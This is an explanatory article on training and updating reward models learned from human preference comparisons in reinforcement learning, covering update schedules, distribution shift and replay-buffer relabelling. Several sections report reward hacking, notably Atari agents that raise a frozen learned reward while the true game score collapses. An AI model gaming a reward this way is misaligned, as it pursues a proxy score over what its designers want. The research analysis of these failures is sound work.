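# Updating reward models learned from human preferences: schedules, meta-learning and stability

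## What is a reward model learned from comparisons, and what does updating it involve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns to maximise the total reward over many steps. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most other tasks have no such number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer would need to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the designer wanted.

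Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the formula with human judgement. A person looks at two short pieces of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give higher scores to the behaviour that people prefer, and the agent then trains on those scores as if they were an ordinary reward. This approach is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), especially in work on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider category, since it also includes corrections, advice and other kinds of feedback.

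The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so comparisons from the first hour of training may have little to do with what it does in the tenth. Most systems for robots and games therefore keep collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model while the agent trains. Each refit changes the scores, and so changes the goal the agent is learning to reach.

### The training loop

Christiano and his co-authors, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, described the loop that most later work on robots and games follows. It contains two neural networks, the reward model and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. Three processes run at the same time.

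Training consists of three processes that run without waiting for one another. In the first, the policy controls the robot or plays the game, the reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of those scores. The second cuts segments one to two seconds long from this behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks one, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the program discards it. The third refits the reward model by supervised learning, training it to predict the recorded choices, and sends the newest version back to the agent.

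Learning a reward model from comparisons is appealing because it takes little human time. Contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

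People gave feedback on less than 1% of what these agents did. For the rest, the agents relied on the reward model's estimates, and updating is meant to keep those estimates accurate.

### From comparisons to scores

A person judges a whole segment, while the reward model scores single steps. To connect the two, the method adds up the scores of all the steps in a segment. Writing R(A) and R(B) for the sums of two segments A and B, the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

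$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}$$

Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y_A \ln P(A \succ B) + y_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

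Here y_A is 1 and y_B is 0 if the person preferred A, y_A is 0 and y_B is 1 if the person preferred B, and both are one half if the comparison was a tie.

Suppose the reward model's scores for the steps of segment A add up to 2.0 and those for segment B add up to 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss on this comparison is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person prefers B. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so an answer that contradicts the model's prediction produces a gradient on the score difference about 2.7 times as large as one that confirms it.

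Only the difference between the sums enters the formula, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. The comparisons therefore do not fix the reward's zero point, and two successive reward models can predict every human choice equally well while giving the agent different rewards. Partly for this reason, Christiano and his co-authors normalised the rewards to zero mean and a constant spread.

The answers are also coarse. In the robotics tasks a segment of 1.5 seconds covered between 15 and 60 steps, and nothing in the answer shows which of those steps earned the preference; the network has to work that out from many comparisons. Nor does a comparison show how much better one segment is. As Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out, a person who sees two bad segments can at best call them equal, with no way to record that both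 are bad. (Their own method asks for ratings instead.)

People press the wrong key at some steady rate, even when one segment is plainly better. The formula above gives such mistakes almost zero probability when the score gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and, more importantly, prevents a single mistake on a pair with a large score gap from producing an enormous loss.

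The basic recipe has lasted. *PrefO2O* (2026), a recent preference-based method, still defines segments, summed rewards and the loss in this way.

### How the agent learns, and who answers the comparisons

How an update affects the agent depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms train a Q-function alongside the policy, or derive the policy from it. A Q-function estimates the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. These estimates depend on the reward model, so updating the model makes the old estimates wrong to some degree.

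On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done, while off-policy algorithms also learn from older experience stored in a replay buffer. Kaufmann and colleagues describe on-policy training as usually more stable and off-policy training as needing less data. When the reward model changes, the rewards in the buffer are out of date because earlier versions of the model computed them. Christiano and his co-authors avoided this problem by choosing on-policy algorithms. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an off-policy algorithm for simulated robots, recomputes the stored rewards after each update to the reward model.

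Many systems train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble. Christiano and colleagues used three in most of their experiments, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. They averaged the models' outputs to get the reward. They treated disagreement between the models as a sign that the reward was uncertain, and used it to choose which pairs to show people.

Experiments often replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that looks up a hidden true reward and picks whichever segment has more of it. A scripted teacher answers instantly and for free, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure how well the agent performs. But it is also far more consistent than a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, includes scripted teachers with deliberate faults: one gives the wrong answer 10% of the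 time, another puts more weight on the end of the clip, and another skips pairs in which neither segment shows much of the desired behaviour. The two leading methods it tested performed fairly well when the teacher answered correctly, but often poorly when it made mistakes.

Even scripted teachers that make errors only roughly approximate people. In the experiments in *Preference Transformer* (2023), the older methods did better with scripted teachers than with real ones on some easy tasks, which suggests that scripted results can overstate how well a method works with people. Yet a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024, cited by Kharyal and colleagues, found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on human participants other than themselves.

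### The four parts of an update schedule

It is common to ask "how often" a system updates its reward model, as if one number settled the matter. There are really four choices:

- how often the program requests new comparisons;
- how many it requests at a time;
- how many gradient steps, or small corrections to its parameters, the reward model takes on them;
- how long the agent trains before the reward changes again, called the update interval.

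In *PEBBLE*, the agent trains for a fixed number of steps and then stops for a feedback session. The program selects a batch of segment pairs, the teacher compares the segments in each pair, and the program updates the reward model with a series of gradient steps on small random samples from all the comparisons gathered so far. The agent then resumes training on the new reward until the next session.

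In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues asked for 140 comparisons on a simulated two-legged walker every 20,000 agent steps, or roughly every 20 attempts at the task. They reached their limit of 1,400 comparisons after ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps of feedback-guided training. For a four-legged robot, they kept the same interval and limit but asked for 70 comparisons per session, which spread the feedback over twenty sessions and twice as much of the agent's learning.

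Their settings for robotic manipulation show why the choices need separate names. They asked for 64 comparisons every 2,400 steps on some tasks, such as opening a window, and 128 every 4,800 steps on others, such as opening a drawer. Both settings require about 27 comparisons per thousand steps, so the human effort per step is the same, but the second gives the agent twice as long to adapt to each version of its reward.

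In *PEBBLE*, one number sets both when the teacher answers and when the reward changes, because every session ends in an update. The two can also be scheduled separately, as in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the reward model trained continuously, whether or not new answers had come in. It typically processed one comparison for every ten agent steps and cycled through the latest 3,000 comparisons, so a full pass took about 30,000 steps. The agent's reward was therefore always changing, though each change was small. Meanwhile, the program requested fewer comparisons per step as training went on.

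The number of gradient steps gets less attention than the other choices, perhaps because it requires no human time. It determines how much the reward changes in one update. A handful of steps on 140 new answers will shift the reward model a little towards them, while training until it reproduces every answer may also change the scores of much behaviour that the teacher never saw, since all the scores come from the same network parameters.

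### The central trade-off

At the start of training, the walker mostly falls over. The comparisons from this period are between one fall and another, and a reward model can predict them well by scoring segments on the height of the robot's body. Once the agent has learned to stand, that score gives it little further guidance. A person shown one segment of the robot standing still and another of it taking a clumsy step would prefer the step. The reward model has no comparisons of this kind to learn from, but it still scores the segments, and the agent still trains on those scores.

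Distribution shift is the gap between the behaviour the reward model was trained on and the behaviour it now has to score. A reward model updated too rarely will make errors, sometimes large ones, when scoring new behaviour. When Christiano and his co-authors gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, some of their agents learned bizarre habits.

Each update to the reward model changes the reward for the same action, so the agent faces a non-stationary reward. The policy and Q-function need time to adapt to each new version, and if the next update comes before they have adapted, the agent keeps training toward a changing target. The size of each update also matters, because twenty small updates may disrupt an agent less than two large ones. An update that overfits a few noisy comparisons can also change the reward in a way nobody intended.

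Limited human time makes the balance harder to strike. Collecting comparisons early gives the agent a sensible goal from the outset, when a poor reward model could teach habits that are difficult to undo, but some must be kept for behaviour that the agent has not yet developed. Christiano and colleagues gave this balance as their reason for requesting comparisons less often as training went on. That was a judgement about their own tasks, and it leaves open how much the agent can learn between updates before the reward model goes out of date.

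### How language models differ

With language models, the policy is the model that writes the responses. People compare two whole responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model that developers have retrained to output a score. It gives one score to the entire response, so there are no step scores to add up. The rest of the method is the same, so responses with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 again give a preference probability of 0.73.

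The larger difference is timing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard recipe in which developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on a prepared set of comparisons, and finally run reinforcement learning against it. In this basic form, the reward model stays fixed while the policy learns. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this offline setting, with comparisons collected in advance, from an online one in which developers keep collecting them as the model improves. Developers who do this tend to work in a few large rounds, each with a big batch of comparisons and a retrained reward model, rather than in the many small sessions common in robotics. The reward model then stays fixed during each round, so the policy's responses have longer to drift away from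 any that people have compared.

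## Why not train the reward model once and leave it alone?

A fixed reward model has some advantages. The agent pursues the same goal throughout training. Researchers can repeat an experiment, or compare two learning algorithms, using the same reward. People can finish all their comparisons before the agent starts training.

That last advantage matters because people are hard to fit into a training loop. Christiano and colleagues found that their contractors answered at uneven rates, and they traced irregular progress on the simulated hopping robot to one contractor who departed from the schedule. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), human annotators answered about every six hours, while a scripted teacher answered after every round of training. The agent went through roughly twelve rounds, or 1.2 million steps, in those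 six hours.

Most systems for robots and games are built to update the reward model despite these drawbacks, because a model that starts out accurate can become badly wrong as the agent improves.

### How distribution shift misleads the agent

The reward model scores unfamiliar behaviour by extrapolating from the comparisons it was trained on, and the loss does not penalise errors in those scores.

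Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy. Their method, HERON, replaces the human judge with a program that compares two pieces of behaviour on a ranked list of measurements. For traffic lights, it might compare queue lengths first, and waiting times only if the queues are similar. The reward model's accuracy in predicting these comparisons dropped sharply at step 1,000 of training, when the data changed from random behaviour to that of a trained policy. A change in human taste can't explain the drop, because the program made all the comparisons.

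The agent searches for high scores, so it tends to find behaviours that the reward model scores too high. Lower accuracy might do limited harm if the agent ran into errors at random, since scores that were too high would tend to cancel scores that were too low. Suppose the agent can choose among 100 unfamiliar behaviours that are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 too high on average, and the agent will learn the behaviour that received it. With 1,000 behaviours to choose from, the average error in the highest score rises to about 3.2, so a more thorough search finds larger errors in the same reward model.

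The agent then spends more time on the overrated behaviour, which can take it even further from anything in the comparisons. Nothing interrupts this if the reward model is fixed, but if people keep comparing recent segments, they soon see the behaviour and can mark it down. The error is harder to correct when the reward model scores a good behaviour too low, because the agent avoids that behaviour, so people seldom see it and updating may not help.

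McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, reproduced the attraction to false high scores in an environment small enough to inspect completely. A narrow doorway joins two rooms, and the agent earns its true reward by staying in the inner one. The agent that trained alongside the reward model mostly stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave places in it falsely high scores. McKinney and colleagues then fixed the reward model and directly computed a near-optimal policy for it. Some of these policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Poor training of the new policies can't explain these failures, because the policies were computed to be near-optimal for the reward model.

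An ensemble of five reward models removed these failures, and every new policy did at least as well as the agent from the original run. In the arithmetic above, averaging five independent errors would reduce their standard deviation from 1 to 0.45 and the expected highest error among 100 behaviours from 2.5 to 1.1, which may explain the improvement. Real ensembles gain less because their members learn from overlapping comparisons and share some mistakes.

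### Gathering every comparison at the start

The simplest way to train a reward model once is to collect all the comparisons before the agent has learned anything. Christiano and colleagues tried this in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. Normally, they collected a quarter of the comparisons for the robots and 500 of those for the Atari games from an untrained policy, and the rest as the agent improved. In the ablation, which they called "no online queries", they collected all of them at the beginning of training.

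A scripted teacher gave the answers in both versions. The robotics experiments used 700 comparisons and averaged five runs. The Atari experiments used 5,500 and averaged three runs, although the version without later comparisons appears to have had only 5,000. That difference is small, and the teacher never picked the segment with less true reward, so a shortage of answers or human error is unlikely to have caused what followed.

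The agents that relied on early comparisons performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the states the agent visits change as it learns. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept the ball in play in volleys that repeated the same moves indefinitely.

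A likely explanation is that an untrained agent often misses the ball and rarely wins a point. Comparisons of its play can teach a reward model that missing is bad, but they contain little information about how to win points. An endless volley contains no misses, so nothing in these comparisons would lead the reward model to give it a low reward.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout reinforcement learning. The ablation supports a narrower claim because it changed two things at once. The agent received no new comparisons later in training, and all the earlier comparisons came from very poor play. A fixed reward model trained on better data might still have worked.

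### Reusing a reward model from a successful run

Ibarz and colleagues ran a fairer test on nine Atari games, including three in which an agent must explore extensively before it earns any points (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). Their agents began by imitating recordings of an expert player and then trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. They kept the reward model fixed during each round and trained it between rounds on all the comparisons collected so far. On the schedule with the most feedback, a scripted teacher supplied 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main training began. Each comparison covered two 25-step segments, so the teacher judged at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience.

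For each game, Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent therefore had a fixed reward, learned from comparisons across a whole successful run. If a changing reward were a serious handicap in itself, this agent should have done better than the original, which trained while the reward model was changing. It did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

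In those three games the agent engaged in reward hacking, raising its reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. The reward model's score climbed during training while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues linked this to the timing of the learned reward. Their reward models were fairly accurate over 1,000 steps but less so over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives points just before the agent picks up a treasure, the agent might collect those points repeatedly by approaching the treasure and backing away. Sparse points made learning harder in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because many pairs of segments contained no points and ended in a tie.

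Ibarz and colleagues also saw the game score dip while the reward model's score rose in runs with regular updates, especially when some of the answers were wrong. But these dips were temporary, and reward hacking persisted only when the feedback had stopped. The researchers argued that an exploit soon takes up a noticeable share of the agent's behaviour, so the teacher can mark it down and the next update can correct the score the reward model gives it.

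I give this experiment more weight than the earlier ablation because here the reward model had already trained one good agent. The experiment still used a scripted teacher and one chosen reward model per game. Ibarz and colleagues described no such collapse in the other six games, so a fixed reward model does not always fail, even when a new agent starts from scratch.

A reward model that trained one agent well can mislead the next because the original agent trained on a series of reward models, each corrected for the mistakes that mattered at the time, while the new agent has only the last of them and may behave differently as it learns. McKinney and colleagues found that the comparisons collected during training also matter. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied how long the agent trained between collections of segments while keeping the number of comparisons the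 same. For each setting, they ran the process ten times and trained five new agents on each of the ten fixed reward models.

When the original agent trained for longer between collections, it performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model performed worse. In an example run with 8 million training steps in total, the segments came overwhelmingly from good running. With 1 million steps, they covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggested that the reward model from the longer training had overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a beginner. This is the reverse of the problem in Pong, where the comparisons came only from a beginner's play. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, and they found no significant effect of this kind in their small two-room environments.

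This matters if the developer wants to reuse the reward model later, to train a larger network or try a better algorithm, because the reward model then has to work on its own. A developer who needs only one policy for one environment can discard the reward model after training, as McKinney and colleagues noted.

A later paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), reports a more encouraging result. Its method starts with a designer's imperfect reward and uses preferences to learn a correction. New policies trained on the repaired reward generally continued to perform well, even when training ran longer than it had during the repair. The exception was a glucose-monitoring task, where performance deteriorated after substantially more training steps. The paper recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. This fits the selection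 argument above, since an agent that trains for longer has more chances to find the remaining errors in the reward.

### When a fixed reward model is enough

Offline preference-based learning collects no new behaviour. People compare segments from stored recordings of robots, humans or earlier agents, and a reward model learns from their answers. This model then scores every recorded step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored recordings. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses this protocol to test its own method of inferring rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the problem with two fixed datasets, one of compared pairs and one of unlabelled pairs.

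A fixed reward model can work here because many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so the agent is less likely to reach states where the reward model's errors have gone unchecked. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a performance guarantee for a "pessimistic" method, which judges policies by cautious estimates of their value. The proof assumes that the recorded pairs are independent samples from a single source and that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, though real people's answers follow it only roughly.

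Experiments with real human comparisons have led to similar conclusions. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested offline methods on simulated robots that walk, navigate mazes and handle objects. Their own method, STAR, limits how large a gap the reward model learns between two segments and avoids relying on actions outside the recordings. The table gives average scores for STAR, two other kinds of reward model, and an established offline algorithm given the true reward.

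| Tasks | True reward | Plain reward model | *Preference Transformer* | STAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mazes (AntMaze) | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 91.5 |
| Handling objects (success rate, %) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

In the mazes, STAR almost matched the agent with the true reward, while the plain reward model reached about a third of that agent's score. I wouldn't read much into the gap of 0.1 between STAR and that agent, because STAR's standard deviations on the individual mazes ranged from 10 to 17 points and the two used different learning algorithms. The plain model's low score is more informative because it shows that good recordings did not make up for a poor reward model on these tasks.

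On some offline tasks, an agent may do well even with a poor reward model. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the true rewards in many standard datasets with zeros or another constant. The resulting policy often did as well as one trained on the true rewards, or better. If most of the recordings show competent behaviour, an algorithm that stays close to them will do well almost regardless of the reward. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is good. Shin and colleagues recommended testing on more varied recordings, or on recordings of several different tasks, where the choice of reward changes what the agent learns.

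The learning algorithm also affects how accurate the reward model needs to be. *LEASE* (2024) distinguishes model-free algorithms, which learn directly from the recordings, from model-based ones, which also learn to predict the environment and train on the experience they generate. According to its analysis, model-based algorithms are more sensitive to errors in the reward model and generally need a more accurate one.

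Good coverage can make a fixed reward model workable outside robotics too. Bukharin and colleagues updated the reward model repeatedly in their classic control and traffic tasks, where they had no good policy to start from, but trained it only once for writing computer programs. For that task, they started with a language model that had already learned from expert solutions, sampled 20 programs per problem, and trained the reward model on comparisons among these and some of the expert programs. The policy then learned from the same set of programs, so the reward model did not have to score anything new. With 50 attempts per problem, the system solved 10.2% of the test problems, compared with 9.8% for a leading hand-designed reward. They did not compare their fixed reward model with a repeatedly updated one, and they also tuned a multiplier that could raise the reward of programs that passed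 their tests.

The recordings need not show all of the desired behaviour. In one experiment by Shin and colleagues, the recordings showed a simulated robot making trips only between random points in a maze. From comparisons of short segments of these trips, the robot learned to circle the maze anticlockwise without stopping. No recording contained a full circuit, but the offline algorithm joined parts of the trips to make one. If a walking robot has so far only fallen over, its recordings contain no steps to join, and it has to take its first steps before anyone can compare them.

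## What does a change of reward model do to the agent that is learning from it?

When the reward model changes during training, parts of the agent become out of date. The Q-function still predicts total reward under the old model, and an off-policy agent's replay buffer still holds rewards computed by the old model. The new rewards can also have a different average or spread, even when both models rank behaviour in the same order.

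### A worked example

A Q-function learns from its own later estimates. The estimate for one step should equal the reward for that step plus the estimate for the next step, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Training shrinks the squared difference between the two sides:

$$\left[\, Q(s,a) - \left( r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \right) \right]^2$$

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

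A robot standing still can be modeled as a state with a single action that leads back to the same state. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward model that gives 1.0 per step, the agent's estimate of the action's value, Q, settles where Q = 1.0 + 0.99Q, which gives Q = 100. People then compare standing with walking, and the updated reward model gives standing only 0.2 per step. The correct value is now 0.2/0.01, or 20.

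If half the steps in the replay buffer keep the old reward of 1.0 and half have the new reward of 0.2, random sampling gives the algorithm equal numbers of training targets with each. The estimate that minimises the squared error follows the average reward, 0.6, so the Q-function tends to 60. Further training on the same buffer won't bring it any closer to 20, because 60 is the best fit to those data.

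An error of this size can change what the agent does. For example, the agent may have to choose between the standing state and a state that earns 0.4 per step under both reward models, and so is worth 40. The second state is now worth twice as much as the first, but an agent that still values standing at 60 will keep choosing to stand.

New experience dilutes the old rewards only slowly. If the reward model changes at step 200,000 and the buffer keeps everything, the agent needs another 200,000 steps before half the buffer has rewards from the new model. In practice, the reward model will have changed again by then, and the buffer will contain rewards from many different models.

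### Shifts in the zero point and scale

Preference comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so an update can add a constant to every reward. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises every correct Q-value by 10. The best behaviour stays the same, but the agent has to relearn all its Q-values, and it may do so faster in some states than in others.

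If an episode can end early, for instance when the robot falls, the constant also changes which behaviour is best, because the agent receives it more times in a longer episode. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason. An ending gives the agent information about the task that should have come from human feedback.

The spread of the scores can drift too. If the teacher is consistent, a reward model can fit the same answers better by multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1, so longer training tends to stretch them. For example, widening the gap between two scores from 1 to 4 raises the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the higher-scored option from 0.73 to 0.98. When the rewards double, the correct Q-values also double. Many algorithms also reward the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions, and doubling the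 other rewards halves the relative weight of that term unless the algorithm adjusts it.

The normalisation that Christiano and colleagues used removes much of this drift. They normalised each reward model in the ensemble separately, setting the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. They chose 0.05 for convenience, because it let them keep the learning settings they used with the real game scores. Lee and colleagues instead passed the output through a function that keeps every score between −1 and 1. With a discount of 0.99, this limits the total discounted reward to between −100 and 100, but the scores can still spread out within their range during training.

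Neither method helps when the new reward model ranks behaviours differently from the old one. In the example, standing really is less valuable than the alternative now, and the agent has to learn that.

### Learning only from fresh experience

The on-policy agents of Christiano and colleagues discarded each batch of experience after learning from it, so they kept no old rewards. On-policy algorithms usually also learn an estimate of future reward. Updating the reward model makes this estimate partly wrong, but the algorithms combine it with rewards from the latest batch.

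The policy itself can still be poorly prepared for a new reward. The algorithm for the robots, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring. If the policy has settled on nearly the same action every time before the reward changes, the agent will rarely try the actions that now earn more reward, so it has little chance to learn that they are better.

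Christiano and colleagues therefore increased the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable actions. They set it to 0.01 on every robotics task except a swimming robot, where they used 0.001. This was the only reinforcement learning setting they changed from the values known to work with ordinary rewards. For Atari, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes over the initial comparisons before the agent started learning. This was meant to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

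Even with these precautions, training the robots on learned rewards was less stable and more variable than training on the true reward, although average performance was similar. On-policy learning also needs more experience, which matters a great deal on a physical robot.

### Relabelling the replay buffer

Lee and colleagues wanted the efficiency of off-policy learning without the old rewards. PEBBLE combines the reward model with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a Q-function and a policy together. It works as follows:

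1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent explores without any human feedback. It earns a reward for reaching states that are far from those already in its buffer, so that the teacher will have varied behaviour to compare.
2. At each feedback session, the program updates the reward model on the teacher's comparisons.
3. The program runs the new reward model over the entire replay buffer and replaces every stored reward.
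4. The agent goes back to collecting experience, which the current reward model scores, and trains its Q-function and policy on random samples from the buffer. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

In the worked example, step 3 changes every stored 1.0 to 0.2. The Q-function then tends to the correct value of 20.

Relabelling works because the reward model can score any state and action, no matter when the agent visited them. It also lets the agent learn the task from steps it took during the exploration phase, when it was rewarded for novelty rather than for progress on the task.

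Relabeling the buffer takes computation but no additional human time. Bai and colleagues, whose method also relabels it, note that the computation can become heavy as the number of stored steps grows.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on Quadruped-walk, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk. They gave the agent 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher and averaged the results over ten runs. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final level. The versions with and without relabelling used the same learning algorithm, so this is direct evidence that training on old rewards harms learning, though it comes from only one task with an error-free teacher.

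The PEBBLE paper also compares PEBBLE with Preference PPO, its own version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also did better on six robot-arm tasks, where Preference PPO had a comparable or greater amount of feedback.

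Measuring each method against its own learning algorithm is sensible, because SAC and PPO learn at different speeds. But besides relabelling, PEBBLE also had the exploration phase and a different rule for choosing comparisons. Preference PPO improved on two of the three tasks when Lee and colleagues gave it the exploration phase too.

Off-policy learning with relabelling can work well, but later results show that its advantage depends on the task. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared PEBBLE, which learns this way, with Preference PPO, giving each 500 comparisons. It reported each method's average return during training as a percentage of what an agent with the true reward earned. On Quadruped-walk, Preference PPO reached 80% and PEBBLE 56%. On Cheetah-run, a running task, Preference PPO reached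 62% and PEBBLE 86%.

### What relabelling does not repair

Relabelling corrects the data but does not change the Q-function's parameters, which were learned under the old reward. In the example, the Q-function's estimate is still 100 immediately after the program changes every reward to 0.2, and further training must then lower it to 20.

This can take a long time because the Q-function learns from its own estimates. If training repeatedly replaced the estimated value of standing, Q, with exactly 0.2 + 0.99Q, the first replacement would lower it from 100 to 99.2. Each replacement would remove only 1% of the remaining error. The estimate would fall below 40 after 138 replacements, and the agent at the fork would then switch branches.

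SAC is slower still because, to keep learning steady, it computes its targets from a delayed copy of the Q-function. In PEBBLE's settings, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current Q-function on every second gradient step. Even if the Q-function matched its targets perfectly, its estimate in the example would still be about 69 after 20,000 gradient steps. On PEBBLE's walking tasks, the next feedback session begins at that point if the agent takes one gradient step per environment step. The agent would switch branches only after about 55,000 gradient steps.

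A closed loop with no other rewards is close to the worst case, and a fall from 1.0 to 0.2 is a large change. Agents often choose between actions that differ in their immediate reward, and the Q-function reflects that difference much sooner. An error that is equal for every action also does no harm, because only the differences between actions affect the choice. But the calculation shows why the agent's estimates can be wrong even when the rewards in the buffer are correct, and why the length of the update interval matters.

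The program could discard the Q-function and learn a new one. PEBBLE does this once, at the end of the exploration phase, when the Q-function has been trained to predict novelty. It keeps the policy and the replay buffer. After later updates it also keeps the Q-function, which is reasonable when the new reward is similar enough to the old one that most of what the agent has learned still applies.

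Relabelling also can't fix a bad reward model. If an update scores some behaviour too highly, relabelling applies that score to every stored step where the behaviour appears, so the agent learns the mistake from old experience as well as new.

### Are steadier rewards better rewards?

If large changes in the reward cause trouble, one remedy is a steadier reward model, which gives the same step a similar score before and after an update. Steadiness does not guarantee accuracy, which is how well the scores agree with what people want. A model that scored every step at zero would be perfectly steady but useless. Improving accuracy can also require a less steady model, because an update that corrects a serious mistake has to change some scores a lot.

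Metcalf and colleagues measured both in their work on REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics). An ordinary reward model learns only from the segments that the teacher has compared. Fifty comparisons between pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps. REED also uses the rest of the replay buffer. Before each feedback session, the program trains part of the reward network to predict what follows from each action, which requires no human answers. The network thereby learns an internal description of states and actions, which the program then uses to fit the reward to the comparisons. This is meant to give similar rewards to actions with similar results, even if nobody has compared them.

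To measure how steady the reward model was, Metcalf and colleagues scored each step in the replay buffer with successive versions of the model and calculated the variance of those scores. They did this for ten runs on Walker-walk, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, and on Quadruped-walk. The variance was lower under REED than under plain PEBBLE when there were few comparisons, but hardly differed when there were 500 or more.

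The agents' performance followed a different pattern. The table gives the average return during training as a share of what SAC earned with the true reward. The experiments used an error-free scripted teacher and ten runs. Where the REED column has two numbers, they are for REED's two versions, which train the prediction differently.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
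| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88–0.94 |

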